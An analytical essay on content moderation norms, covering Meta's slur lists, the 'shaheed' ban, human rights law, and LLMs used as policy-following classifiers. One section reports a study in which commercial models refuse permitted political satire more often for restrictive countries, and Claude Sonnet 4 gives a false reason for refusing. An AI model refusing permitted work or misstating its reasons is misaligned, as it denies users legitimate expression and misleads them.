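The case for letting each country's law decide is that many legislatures answer to voters and many courts hear both sides, whereas Meta is unelected. Under that rule, the Dutch video would have stayed up, since the costume was legal in the Netherlands.

However, national law permits much cruel speech, and countries draw the line in different places. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the main treaty on civil and political rights requires governments to ban hate speech, while US courts forbid the US government to do so. A platform that enforced only American law would leave the jeering stranger's caption up. If he posted it in Texas about six men in Amsterdam, it is also unclear which country's law should apply.

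Some laws also exist to protect rulers from criticism. When somebody reports that a post breaks a country's law but it doesn't break Meta's own rules, Meta may block it in that country only. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) counts over 35 million such restrictions on Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025 and over 27 million in the second. These totals give little idea of how often governments suppress criticism, because they are inflated by a few countries that oblige Meta to block material automatically. Meta attributed the fall to fewer automatic blocks in Indonesia.

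In August 2026, according to Meta's *Content Restrictions Case studies*, Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security told the company to block 100 Facebook pages and profiles associated with activists and political organisations abroad. None broke Meta's rules, but Meta temporarily blocked 23 of them in Vietnam. It took no action on the other 77. A Saudi order that month covered 183 accounts, pages and profiles, and the material included political satire and reporting on regional conflicts. Meta removed 92 of them for breaking its own standards and blocked the other 91 in Saudi Arabia, so all 183 became unavailable there.

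Meta can argue in its defence that a total ban on its services would silence more people than a partial block, and that readers elsewhere can still see the blocked pages. Geo-blocking at least confines a restrictive law's effects to the country that passed it, but language models may not confine them in the same way.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tested 10 commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It covered five jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against criticising authority (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that lack such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each jurisdiction, researchers asked the models to write a protest flyer criticising a leader or institution and a limerick satirising one. They sent every request in English from an Australian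 internet address in March 2026, and repeated it five times.

On average, the models refused 34% of these requests about the restrictive jurisdictions and 14% of those about the countries with stronger protection of expression. After adjusting for differences between models and targets, the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only ten jurisdictions, and its confidence interval is 2.75 to 27.

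The averages also hide large differences between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast never refused, and GPT-5.2 refused 23% of requests about the permissive group and 24% about the restrictive one. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose from 16% for the permissive group to 59% for the restrictive one, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from zero to 30%. Developers can evidently build a model without this gap between the groups.

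Some of the refusals came with false explanations. Claude Sonnet 4 refused in four of five attempts to write a flyer against Turkey's president, and it once said that it could not target a political figure in any country. But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

The Oversight Board could not tell why the gap arises. The models may have absorbed it from their training data, or developers may have trained them to be cautious. Fortune (2026) described a study in *Nature* showing that Chinese state-controlled media gets into training data and can influence what models say about China. Law is probably not the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, which strongly protects speech, and only 7.5% of those about the other four permissive countries.

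The Board tested only what models will write, so its results don't show that a moderation system built on one of these models would remove Australians' posts mocking the King of Thailand. Platforms increasingly use such models for moderation, so they should check whether their own systems would remove such posts.

### Local majorities, online communities and personal filters

In a 2017 open letter, *Building Global Community*, Zuckerberg proposed letting users choose how much nudity, violence and profanity they saw. For anyone who made no choice, the default would be whatever most people in their region had chosen.

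This suits a word like "indecent", which seems to depend partly on what people nearby are used to, and people in different countries give different answers when researchers ask them. It suits minorities much less well, because in a region where most people disapprove of homosexuality, the majority might remove the friends' photograph with any caption or none. According to a Cato Institute essay, majorities often oppose free speech in concrete cases, and elites support it more on average. Democracies deal with this by preventing the majority from overriding some rights. A platform could do the same, but somebody other than the majority would have to choose those rights.

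When Facebook announced its ban, The Next Web reported that many Dutch people firmly opposed any change to Zwarte Piet, although more and more cities were replacing the blackface. A vote in the Netherlands might well have kept the video up. A vote could have gone differently in Curaçao, a Caribbean island in the Kingdom of the Netherlands where some of the video's viewers lived and most people have African ancestry.

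Smaller groups avoid some of this trouble because people choose to join them. On Reddit, volunteer moderators write the rules of each forum, subject to the company's site-wide rules. A forum for gay men could welcome the friends' caption and ban the jeering stranger, and its moderators would know far more about the word than a contractor with a queue of posts to clear. The Dutch family's friends and relations were also a small group, and they seem to have enjoyed the video.

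But a forum whose members enjoy degrading outsiders also has norms, which its moderators will enforce faithfully. A community can also harm somebody who never joined it. The members of the village's public group might be happy to have the photograph there, but it would still expose the friend who grew up among them. Site-wide rules can forbid such things, but they again raise the question of who writes the rules. And a Facebook timeline isn't really a community, since somebody who could see the Dutch video disliked it enough to report it.

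Personal filters go further and let each reader decide. Mike Masnick argued in *Protocols, Not Platforms* (2019) that services should open themselves to competing filters, so that users could pick a strict or lax one without a company choosing for everybody. This would settle many disputes about taste. The older gay man who never wants to see the slur again could hide it, and the author could keep using it. The friend who receives the picture every hour could block the sender.

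Personal filters don't prevent harm that comes from what other people see. The friend exposed by the photograph is in danger because his neighbours can see it, and his own settings don't affect theirs. A Black child in the Netherlands could hide every picture of Zwarte Piet and still have classmates who had seen them all. Filters also don't stop other users from acting on incitement or on a stranger's home address, and hiding images of child abuse from users who don't want to see them doesn't help the victims.

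### International human rights law

One attraction of human rights law is that no single company or government wrote it. Its central text on speech is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty. The article protects all kinds of expression, including the deeply offensive, and allows a state to restrict expression only if the restriction passes a three-part test.

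The test begins with legality, meaning the rule must be clear and public enough for people to know what it forbids. Meta's slur rule is weak on this point: in 2022 the Oversight Board found that users could not see the lists of banned words. Next, the restriction must have one of the few legitimate aims the covenant allows: protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. Sparing people offence is not enough by itself. The stranger's dislike of the word would therefore not justify removing the photograph, but protecting gay users from discrimination could.

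The last part, necessity and proportionality, usually decides the case. The restriction must be able to achieve its aim, be the least intrusive measure that would, and limit expression only in proportion to what it protects. If a warning screen would protect readers well enough, the platform should not delete the friends' post.

The covenant binds states, and for a long time few people thought of applying it to Facebook. David Kaye (2018), then the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of expression, proposed that companies apply human rights standards at every stage of their work, from drafting rules to enforcing them. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces his complaint that companies had created a "platform law" with little clarity, consistency or accountability. He wanted them to treat human rights law as the authoritative global standard, instead of states' varying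 laws or the companies' own private interests. He also thought this would help them resist authoritarian demands, presumably because a company that refuses a ministry can then cite a treaty as well as its own terms of service.

The idea quickly gained acceptance. Evelyn Douek wrote in *New U.N. Report on Online Hate Speech* (2019) that it had been fairly far from the mainstream before Kaye's report, but that this had since changed. The Oversight Board now applies it when deciding cases, relying on the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary framework from 2011.

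In the Dutch case, the Oversight Board's members all agreed that Facebook's rule met the first two parts of the test, but they split over necessity. The rule named blackface explicitly, and Facebook had released a video in Dutch to explain it. They also agreed that protecting Black people from discrimination was a legitimate aim.

The majority relied on cumulative harm, reasoning that one family video does little but a platform full of such caricatures would create a degrading environment for Black people, affect children's health and self-esteem, and make violence more likely to be tolerated. They thought warning screens were too weak to prevent this and judging each user's intent would be unworkable at scale. They also noted that families could still post a Piet without blackface.

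The minority answered that nobody had shown a causal link between posts like this one and the harm. They argued that if a platform may remove a harmless post because many similar posts would together be harmful, its rule becomes hard to distinguish from one that protects people's feelings. They also worried that a company was intervening in a debate that Dutch society was still having.

The Board accepted that human rights law would not let a state impose a general ban on blackface, but the majority said a company may go further than a state if it explains why. Facebook could therefore delete the video even though the same law protected it from the Dutch government.

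In *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*, Douek (2021) is sympathetic to applying human rights law to content moderation, but argues that it gives platforms little practical guidance in many, perhaps most, difficult cases, because its norms are indeterminate and contested. She worries that platforms will gain legitimacy they haven't earned by describing their own choices in the language of human rights.

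Later decisions support her. In April 2025 a majority of the Oversight Board left up two posts showing South Africa's apartheid-era flag. It found that the posts broke one of Meta's rules but that removing them was not the least intrusive way to deal with the harm. It is hard to explain why less intrusive measures were adequate for the apartheid flag but not for a children's party. *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025), on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, suggests that the Board was becoming more permissive. The evidence is mixed, because in the same batch of decisions a majority ordered Meta to take down a Polish political party's post that used a racist slur.

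A reply published by Tech Policy Press points out that indeterminacy is not unique to content moderation, since international law generally becomes more definite as people interpret and apply it. That is reasonable, and the Board's published decisions, including dissents, are a start. For now, though, the people interpreting the law are also deciding much of what it requires.

A universalist still faces the question of who states the universal norm. In 1947, while the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the American Anthropological Association asked how the declaration could avoid merely stating the values of Western Europe and America. The drafters could partly answer this, since they included Chinese, Lebanese and Indian delegates, and no state voted against the text in the General Assembly in 1948, though eight abstained. But agreement on a text does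 not settle who applies it. Dvoskin (2023), in *Expert Governance of Online Speech*, argues that the human rights approach gives power to experts under the illusion of empowering the people. The Board received 22 public comments on the Dutch case, and 15 of them came from the United States and Canada.

### The people a post targets

Mari Matsuda, an American legal scholar, argued in *Public Response to Racist Speech* (1989) that the law should start from the experience of the people racist speech targets, because others tend to underrate the harm. Members of the targeted group also know which words are affectionate. If the reporting stranger is straight, gay men would be much better placed than he is to understand the friends' caption.

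For the Dutch video, this answer favours removal. A UN committee found that many people of African descent experience Zwarte Piet as a vestige of slavery. The Dutch children's ombudsman concluded that the figure can contribute to bullying and exclusion of Black children, and some Black children were reportedly afraid to go to school during the festival. A white parent's assurance that colour doesn't matter is weak evidence against that harm.

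But members of a group do not all agree. Members of the communities that Chance and colleagues consulted disagreed about how to read slurs for their own groups, and the two gay men with different ideas of dignity would disagree about the photograph. A platform that defers to the group must choose which members speak for it, and those with an organisation and a press officer are the easiest to find. If a group can forbid whatever degrades it, it can also silence its critics, including some who need protection. For example, a woman who leaves a strict religion and mocks its clergy may deeply wound many believers, but she may also need protection more than they do.

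Meta limits this risk by distinguishing attacks on people from attacks on concepts and institutions, which it mostly allows. That helps the woman if she mocks the clergy's doctrines, but less if she mocks believers. A more modest version of the answer lets members of the group decide what a word means and how much it hurts, but doesn't let them veto what others may say. Matsuda's argument supports at least that much. There is still the problem of how many votes each group should have when its members' judgements conflict with other people's.

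### Principles that rivals can share

Large platforms already combine these answers. Meta applies its own standard worldwide, blocks some posts only in certain countries, and lets its Oversight Board apply human rights law to a few cases afterwards. A platform that combines answers still needs a rule for when they conflict, and people who disagree about Zwarte Piet will also disagree about that rule.

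In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls addressed a similar problem. He asked how citizens who will never share a religion or a philosophy could accept common political principles for better reasons than fear of each other. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which each group supports the same principles for reasons drawn from its own beliefs. A Catholic may support religious freedom because faith must be voluntary, and an atheist because the state should not interfere with belief. These reasons still hold if one group grows strong enough to impose its beliefs on the others, so the arrangement is more stable than a truce.

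In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued that AI designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. If designers instead tried to find the true moral theory and build it into machines, they would be imposing it on people who reasonably reject it. One candidate is human rights, for which philosophers have found support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Gabriel also considered principles that people would choose without knowing their own place in society, and voting methods that combine people's actual views.

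Rawls's overlapping consensus answers the relativist fairly well, because people can share principles without agreeing on what makes them true. But shared principles tend to be very general. Dutch people could agree that nobody should humiliate a child for being Black and still disagree about whether Zwarte Piet does so. Rawls was also writing about citizens of one democracy who accept each other as equals and expect to go on living together. Facebook's users have made no such commitment, and some of their governments reject the principles outright.

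People may find it easier to agree about procedure. The Board members who split over the Dutch video agreed that removing it without an adequate explanation could seem unfair. Facebook had told the user only that the post broke its hate speech standard, without mentioning blackface. The Board recommended that the company always tell users which specific rule it is enforcing.

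## Writing the policy for people and for models

Once a platform has chosen whose norms to apply, it has to write them in a form that thousands of reviewers, or a model, can apply consistently. This step is called operationalisation. Besides wording the rules, it includes building the training data, setting the score at which a classifier acts, and teaching raters to use the guidelines, according to the Spotify paper *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025).

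### From a harm to a test

Suppose a policy team is writing the rule that covers the reported photograph. It starts by stating the harm it wants to prevent, for example that posts containing slurs humiliate or frighten people because of their sexual orientation. It also has to say whose harm counts. Here it chooses to protect the people a post describes or addresses, and accepts that some other readers will see a word they hate.

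Reviewers cannot observe humiliation, so the team looks for visible signs of it. These might include whether the post contains a listed slur, whom the slur refers to, what the author says about himself, and how the people in the picture reply. Each sign is only evidence of humiliation. Friendly replies from the six men suggest that nobody feels humiliated, but one of them may be playing along.

The team then writes the test, which states what combination of signs makes a post a violation and what to do when a sign is missing. The instruction about missing signs can matter more than all the others. According to Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists*, when context is lacking and no permitted use is apparent, "we err towards considering the content violating". Under that default, Meta would probably remove the friends' caption, even though it allows reclaimed slurs.

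The team then writes exceptions and examples. Examples are most instructive in pairs that differ in one fact, such as the friends' post with affectionate replies and the same post with a reply from one of the six asking the author to delete it. Finally, the team tests the draft on edge cases. Palla and colleagues describe raters inventing awkward scenarios for a draft policy and reporting what they could not decide. If testers keep asking about newspapers that quote a slur, the team needs another exception. If they keep arguing about the older gay man who never wants to see the word, they disagree about the harm, which rewording the test will not resolve.

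### Three drafts of one rule

The team could write three different rules for the photograph. A banned word list would read "Remove any post that contains a listed slur." A list with a self-reference exception would add "unless the author makes clear in the post that he is using the word for himself or his own group." A broad standard would read "Remove posts that degrade people because of their sexual orientation."

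| Post | Right result | Banned word list | List with self-reference exception | Broad standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The friends' photograph and caption | Stays up | Wrong | Wrong, because the caption doesn't say the author is gay | Depends on whether the reviewer can tell they are friends |
| The same photograph and caption from the jeering stranger | Comes down | Right | Right | Depends on whether the reviewer can tell he is jeering |
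| A gay man's selfie with the caption "Still a proud X at sixty" | Stays up | Wrong | Right | Right |
| A newspaper's report of the slur that someone shouted at marchers | Stays up | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| "How brave of them to go out looking like that", from the jeering stranger | Comes down | Wrong | Wrong | Right if the reviewer notices the sarcasm |
| "We're both Xs, but you make the rest of us sick", from one gay man to another | Comes down | Right | Wrong | Right |
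| A sermon that calls gay sex a sin, on a platform that permits religious opinion | Stays up | Right | Right | Depends on what the reviewer finds degrading |

The best draft depends on how common each kind of post is, so counting the mistakes in the table would not identify it. If nearly everyone who uses the slur on a service means it as abuse, the word list will make few mistakes there. The self-reference exception allows the selfie, but it also allows one gay man's abuse of another and does not protect the friends' photograph. An exception for friends who accept the word would protect the photograph, provided reviewers can see the replies.

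The standard looks best in the table, but its mistakes are harder to find and fix. We can predict that the word list will remove the newspaper report, but not which sermons the standard will remove, because one reviewer will remove a sermon that another leaves up.

None of the drafts works for the post in the village's public group. Either list would remove it because of the slur, but would leave up the same picture with an innocent caption, even though that would expose the friend just as badly. Posts like these need a separate rule against revealing people's sexuality.

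### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers call a precise test such as the word list a rule, and a broad one such as the ban on degrading posts a standard. Louis Kaplow, in "Rules Versus Standards" (1992), distinguished them by when somebody decides what the law requires. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is set before anyone drives, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed leaves a court to decide afterwards what counts as excessive. A rule therefore takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work every time somebody applies it or tries to predict how others will. Kaplow concluded that rules suit common conduct and standards suit rare conduct.

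Some invented figures show how this works for moderation. Suppose a rule takes 400 hours to write and 10 seconds to apply to a post, and a standard takes 40 hours to write and two minutes to apply. The rule takes 360 more hours to write but saves 110 seconds on each post, so it saves time overall after about 11,800 posts. A large platform could moderate that many posts in a day.

These figures don't account for mistakes. If the rule produces one more wrong decision in every 50 posts than the standard does, the platform saves about an hour and a half of reviewing for each extra mistake. That saving may justify a mistake that leaves up a dull advertisement, but it may not justify one that removes the account of somebody who can speak openly nowhere else.

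Even a carefully written rule can fail to serve its purpose in some cases, as in Fuller's example of the sleeping passenger. Frederick Schauer argued in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that a rule works as a rule only if people enforce it in those cases too. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs to keep them from disturbing customers, and a customer arrives with a quiet, well-trained dog. A waiter who decides by asking whether this dog will disturb anyone is applying the restaurant's purpose directly, and the rule does not affect the decision.

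Fuller would want the waiter to consider the rule's purpose. Schauer thought rigid rules are often useful because they let people plan and keep decisions away from those whose judgement the rule-maker doesn't trust. Both reasons apply to platforms, but keeping a rule secret makes it harder for users to plan. A secret slur list makes reviewers more consistent, but users can only guess what is on it, much as they would have to guess how the platform would apply a standard.

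In a later article, "The Convergence of Rules and Standards" (2003), Schauer argued that people who apply the law tend to soften rules with exceptions and turn standards into sub-rules. Platforms also do both in their internal guidelines, where they turn "hateful" into lists and decision trees and then add exceptions to the lists.

### Devices that platforms use

Meta's hateful conduct policy turns a standard into more specific rules in several ways. Whoever applies it checks for ten listed characteristics, including race, religion and sexual orientation, rather than judging whether a post attacks people for who they are. Age counts only in combination with another characteristic on the list, and occupation gets some protection on the same condition. The policy also sets a numerical threshold by excluding posts about less than half of a group from its ban on the most severe attacks.

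Meta divides attacks into two tiers. The more severe tier covers slurs, comparisons with insects and claims that a whole people are murderers, while the other covers insults about stupidity and calls for exclusion. The policy protects refugees and migrants only from the more severe tier, so a post that compares refugees to cockroaches breaks the policy, but one that calls them stupid does not. Tiers let a platform give partial protection where people disagree about a subject, but the results look arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know the compromise behind them.

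To add a word to a country's slur list, Meta's regional teams study how people there use it, collect at least 50 posts containing it, and send the material to the policy team. That is a reasonable amount of evidence for what a word means at the time, but the meaning can change. The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* describes such a change in "tugeges", which comes from a Kikuyu word for staring in confusion. During Kenya's 2022 election people used it to mock Kikuyu voters, and in January 2024 Meta listed it as an ethnic slur. By then many Kenyans were using it for anyone who blindly followed a politician.

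In early 2025 a Facebook user applied the word to the supporters of a former deputy president. Meta's software removed the comment and put a strike, or penalty mark, on the user's account, and a moderator rejected the user's appeal. Meta took the word off the list that July, after the Board asked about it. The moderator had followed the list correctly, so better training would not have prevented the error. The case was still fairly close, because Kenya's commission on social cohesion had warned in 2024 that the word "dehumanizes people", though it did not propose a ban.

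Exceptions make the lists less rigid. Meta allows slurs in posts that condemn or report on them. It also allows satire if the author mocks the offensive element itself or attributes it to someone else to criticise that person. In one group of cases, the Oversight Board asked for a separate public exception for journalism, because a reporter trying to be impartial might not say that they intend to condemn a slur or raise awareness of it.

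Meta can still fail to apply an exception, as it did with the Arabic post. One of the five wrongly removed posts that the Oversight Board examined in June 2026 was an Indian user's video about Udaiya Chamar, a 19th-century revolutionary who fought British rule. "Chamar" has long been used as an insult against Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste system, and many Dalits have since reclaimed it. It was also the man's name, so the user could hardly have told his story without it.

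Meta bans slurs in advertisements "in any context", including uses it allows in ordinary posts. A flat ban is easier to defend for advertisements because the company is taking money to show the word to strangers, and an advertiser can usually reword the advertisement.

When a rule and its purpose plainly conflict, Meta sometimes decides by the "spirit of the policy". The Oversight Board's *Sri Lanka pharmaceuticals* (2023) concerned a Facebook post that asked for donations of medicines during Sri Lanka's financial crisis. Meta left the post up, reasoning that a strict reading of its policy would defeat the policy's intent. The Board agreed with the result but objected to secret, discretionary exemptions, which users cannot ask for if they do not know about them.

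Meta has also used the spirit of a policy to remove a post, a video of a beautician preparing a 14-year-old girl for marriage. Meta reasoned that its ban on exploiting people should cover support for child marriage, although the policy did not mention such support. The Oversight Board found that the video broke an explicit rule against facilitating forced marriage, so Meta did not need to rely on the policy's spirit. Using a policy's spirit to remove posts is riskier than using it to keep them up, because it penalises people for breaking a rule they had no chance to read.

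### The "shaheed" ban

Meta keeps a list of people and organisations it considers dangerous, including terrorists, drug traffickers and hate groups. For years it removed every post that called a person on the list's most serious tier "shaheed", an Arabic word that English speakers usually translate as "martyr". Meta (2023) asked the Oversight Board whether to continue. The Board's answer, *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (March 2024), reports Meta's estimate that the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

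Meta's policy banned praise of people on the list. Meta reasoned that "shaheed" means "martyr", which is usually praise in English, so it always treated the word as praise. The usual exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation did not apply. A removal also brought a severe strike, and users could quickly lose their accounts as a result. Users could not look up who was on the list, although Meta based it partly on public lists from the US government.

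The translation is the weak step. "Shaheed" can mean someone who bears witness, and it is also a first name and a surname. People use it for those who die in accidents or natural disasters, for soldiers, and for the victims of terrorism. New Zealand's government told the Board that it had used the plural, "shuhada", for the worshippers murdered in Christchurch.

The Board gave examples of posts that Meta would remove under the ban for using the honorific. A resident might complain about the condition of a road whose name included the honorific and the name of a man on Meta's list. A government might announce the man's death in a press release, or a human rights worker might condemn his execution without trial. Meta knew about the problem and had begun reviewing the ban in 2020, but could not agree on a replacement.

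People who supported the ban pointed out that terrorist organisations use the word to glorify killers, and that the promise of such honour may help them recruit. Neither Meta nor the Board found research showing that the word causes violence, though in some individual cases a wish for martyrdom was linked to violent acts. The Board delayed its opinion after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and commissioned a study of how people were using the word. Of more than 12,000 public posts, only two supported Hamas, and nearly all described Palestinian casualties. The researchers could not see posts that Meta had already removed, which weakens this evidence. Meta, which could see them, reported no change in how people used the word.

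The Board advised Meta to stop treating the word "shaheed" as a violation in itself. It said Meta should remove a post that uses the word for a listed person only if the post breaks another rule or contains one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to use or carry one (or a call for others to), or a reference to an attack that is on Meta's list of violent events. Meta had proposed six signals. The Board rejected military language and references to arson or looting as too broad, and dropped calls for violence because another policy already covered them. It also narrowed "known real-world incidents of violence" to events on Meta's list.

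A reviewer can check each of these signals without knowing what the author was thinking. But the signals are imperfect. News organisations in Pakistan, for example, often report a militant's death with a picture of him holding a gun. The Board therefore wanted the exceptions for reporting, discussion and condemnation to apply even when a signal was present.

The order of the questions mattered too. One of Meta's proposals required a reviewer to establish that an exception applied before looking for signals of violence. The reviewer would then have had to interpret the context of every post, including the complaint about the road. The Board preferred to start with the signals, so that most harmless posts would need no exception. Among the members who disagreed, some thought the danger of recruitment justified the full ban, some wanted to keep it until there was better data on both kinds of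 harm, and some preferred to check for an exception first. *Shaheed*, by CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism online, describes the result as a loosening of Meta's rules on glorifying violence.

Meta tested the proposal before accepting it. According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*, its teams took real posts from the countries where the word was common and labelled them under the new guidance, to see which posts three signals would miss that six would have caught. In July 2024 the company announced that using three signals captured the most potentially harmful content without restricting too much speech, and that it would adopt the change in full, but it gave no figures. It also declined to publish the accuracy of its classifiers by language, which would have helped outsiders check whether Arabic speakers were still losing more harmless posts than others.

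After the change, the number of daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%, according to a study by the Board's data team summarised in Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse*. The rise is consistent with the ban having suppressed a good deal of speech. But the count includes posts about people who were never on the list, and news of a war could also raise it. Nor does the count show how many of the extra posts were harmless.

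Meta still puts the burden on users to make their intention clear. Under its current *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy, Meta removes posts about listed people by default when the user's intention is ambiguous. It can therefore remove a photograph of a listed person that someone posts without a caption.

### Giving the policy to a model

Training a classifier means adjusting the model until its outputs match the raters' labels. With policy-as-prompt, the platform skips this training, gives a large language model the written policy and the post, and asks whether the post breaks the policy.

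Policies are much quicker to change when they are written in a prompt, because the platform only has to edit the text. A platform that trains a classifier can rarely afford to relabel all its old examples when it amends a rule, so the classifier may keep enforcing the old version. Language models also weaken Kaplow's case for rules, since they can apply a broad standard to a post in seconds, but they don't weaken the argument that rules are more predictable.

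Unlike a prompt, a set of thousands of labels can capture knowledge that nobody wrote down, and individual raters' mistakes partly cancel out. If raters who knew the slur allowed it in captions between friends, a classifier could learn to do so even if no guideline mentioned friends. A prompt has to state that exception or rely on what the model learned in its original training. Palla and colleagues therefore treat converting a policy into a prompt as a separate challenge. They note that checking the conversion usually means comparing the model's decisions with human labels or expert judgements. The platform still needs labels, though far fewer than it would need to train a classifier.

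Models are also sensitive to a prompt's wording and layout. To test this, Palla and colleagues worked with moderators from a large music platform to label 2,115 requests that users had typed to create playlists. They reported results for six categories, including hate, self-harm and "not violating". They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, several versions of the same policies, differing in punctuation, length or layout but hardly in meaning, and ran each version five times.

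The version with headings and bullet points was the most accurate, and the wordiest was the least accurate. Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with more concise phrasing, were correct 78.90% and 78.97% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet they gave different answers to some requests. This is an example of predictive multiplicity, in which systems with nearly the same overall accuracy disagree about individual cases. Each version got about 210 of every 1,000 requests wrong, but those could have been the same 210 requests or entirely different ones. A platform that compares only the averages would miss that some users lost their posts because of the choice of punctuation.

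The researchers also added facts and examples to the policies in stages, as a platform does over the years. Average accuracy rose, though by different amounts for different categories. This is compatible with the poor result for the wordy version, which used more words to say the same thing. Neither result is strong evidence of how accurate current models are, because GPT-4o-mini was built to be cheap and playlist requests are short. The method is still worth copying. Before a platform adopts a prompt, it can try several equivalent versions and have a person review the posts on which they disagree.

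Palla and colleagues' third concern is technological determinism, the idea that a technology's capacities shape a society's rules. Policy writers may come to prefer rules that models handle well, and platforms whose models struggle with local nuance may adopt similar, simple rules everywhere. They compare this with the American Television Code of the 1950s and 1960s, which pushed local stations towards the same mainstream norms. They present this as a risk and have not measured it. The "shaheed" ban shows that platforms had already simplified their rules to suit large-scale enforcement, so a model that could use context well might allow less crude rules.

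Policy experts now need to understand how models behave, and engineers who adjust a prompt may change the policy without meaning to. When a decision is wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the policy's wording, the model's interpretation of it or both are at fault. Palla and colleagues suggest keeping a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change and the reason for it, though they admit that documenting every comma would be a burden. Platforms should probably do so anyway, since a comma can change whether a post is removed, and software can do most of the recording.

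### Models built to follow a policy

Some developers now train models specifically for this task. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, both of which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes it as a reasoning model that classifies text under whatever written policy the developer supplies. The model also returns its reasoning, which a reviewer can read. A forum for gay men could in principle give it a policy that allows the friends' caption, while a children's site could give it one that bans the word outright.

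In OpenAI's main internal test, the model had to classify each text under several policies at once. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that an answer counted as correct only if it matched the policy experts' labels for every policy. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* gives the scores as 46.3% for the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard and 43.2% for GPT-5, a much bigger general model.

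A model can score below half on this strict test even if it usually applies each policy correctly. If it applied each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all ten right for only 48% of texts. The scores therefore do not measure how often the model would misjudge a post under a single slur rule. They are also more than a year old, and general models have improved a great deal since.

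Trained classifiers are still useful alongside specialised models of this kind. TechInformed reports OpenAI's caution that classifiers trained on large sets of labels can still do better on some complex risks, and that reasoning can be too slow and expensive to use on everything. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for nuanced subjects, for risks with too few labelled examples, and when a good explanation matters more than speed. Reclaimed slurs fit that description. A platform could use a cheaper classifier to find posts that contain a slur, and run the reasoning model only on those.

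Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that better models of this kind would still leave a problem. One technical reason they give is that the moderation policy is only one layer of the model's instructions, and the model's developer sets the layers with higher priority. A forum may write that the slur is welcome among members, but if the developer's instructions or training treat the word as harmful, they may override the forum's rule. A forum that runs its own copy of an open model avoids the developer's hidden instructions, but not the effects of training.

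Their larger argument is that moderators do more than sort posts. People who argue over a hard case work out what their rule means, and volunteers who enforce a community's rules learn how its members talk. If a model takes over enforcement, the community can still edit the prompt but may lose the knowledge needed to edit it well. Neumann and colleagues add that a model cannot take responsibility for a decision, so it should only assist human decisions or supplement human deliberation.

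They present no experiment of their own, and their recommendation would be hard to follow on a service where software already makes a large share of the decisions. They also object that models learn from past language and so lag behind current usage. Written lists have the same fault, as "tugeges" showed, and a prompt is easier to update than a classifier. But somebody first has to notice that a word has changed. On a forum where volunteers no longer read the posts, the moderators would need another way to notice, such as regularly asking members to judge a sample.

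## Collecting judgements: who is asked and how far they differ

A platform needs people's judgements to train a classifier, to check a prompt and to notice when a word changes meaning. Who the raters were and what question they answered determine what those judgements can be used for.

### Two questions for a rater

Suppose a company pays raters to judge the photograph of the six soaked friends. It can ask them "Do you find this hateful?" or "Does this break our rule on slurs?" The older gay man who never wants to see the word again could truthfully answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

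*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, which asks raters for their own beliefs, from prescriptive labelling, which asks them to apply one belief set out in guidelines. A platform can use descriptive labels to find out which posts divide its users, or to train a model that predicts how a particular group would react. It cannot safely use them to train a classifier that enforces its policy, because the raters gave their own views instead of applying the policy. Prescriptive labels suit that job, but a platform can't learn from them whether anybody agrees with the policy.

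Disagreement also means something different under each method. When raters are applying a policy, a disagreement means either that one of them misapplied it or that the policy doesn't settle the case, and the policy team can find out which. When raters are giving their own opinions, they may disagree because their opinions differ or because one of them misread the post, and the labels alone won't show which. Röttger and colleagues complain that most dataset makers had never chosen between the two methods, so their labels are neither a proper survey nor a consistent application of one view.

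In their experiment, 60 people in three groups of 20 labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered whether they personally felt that each post was hateful. Another was given detailed guidelines and answered whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition. The researchers measured agreement within each group with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Kappa was 0.20 for personal feelings, 0.78 with the guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition.

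The short definition didn't increase agreement among the raters, who probably relied on their own views. The detailed guidelines clearly did increase it, but high agreement doesn't make a rule good. Raters applying a list of banned words would agree almost perfectly, but they would all wrongly remove the friends' photograph.

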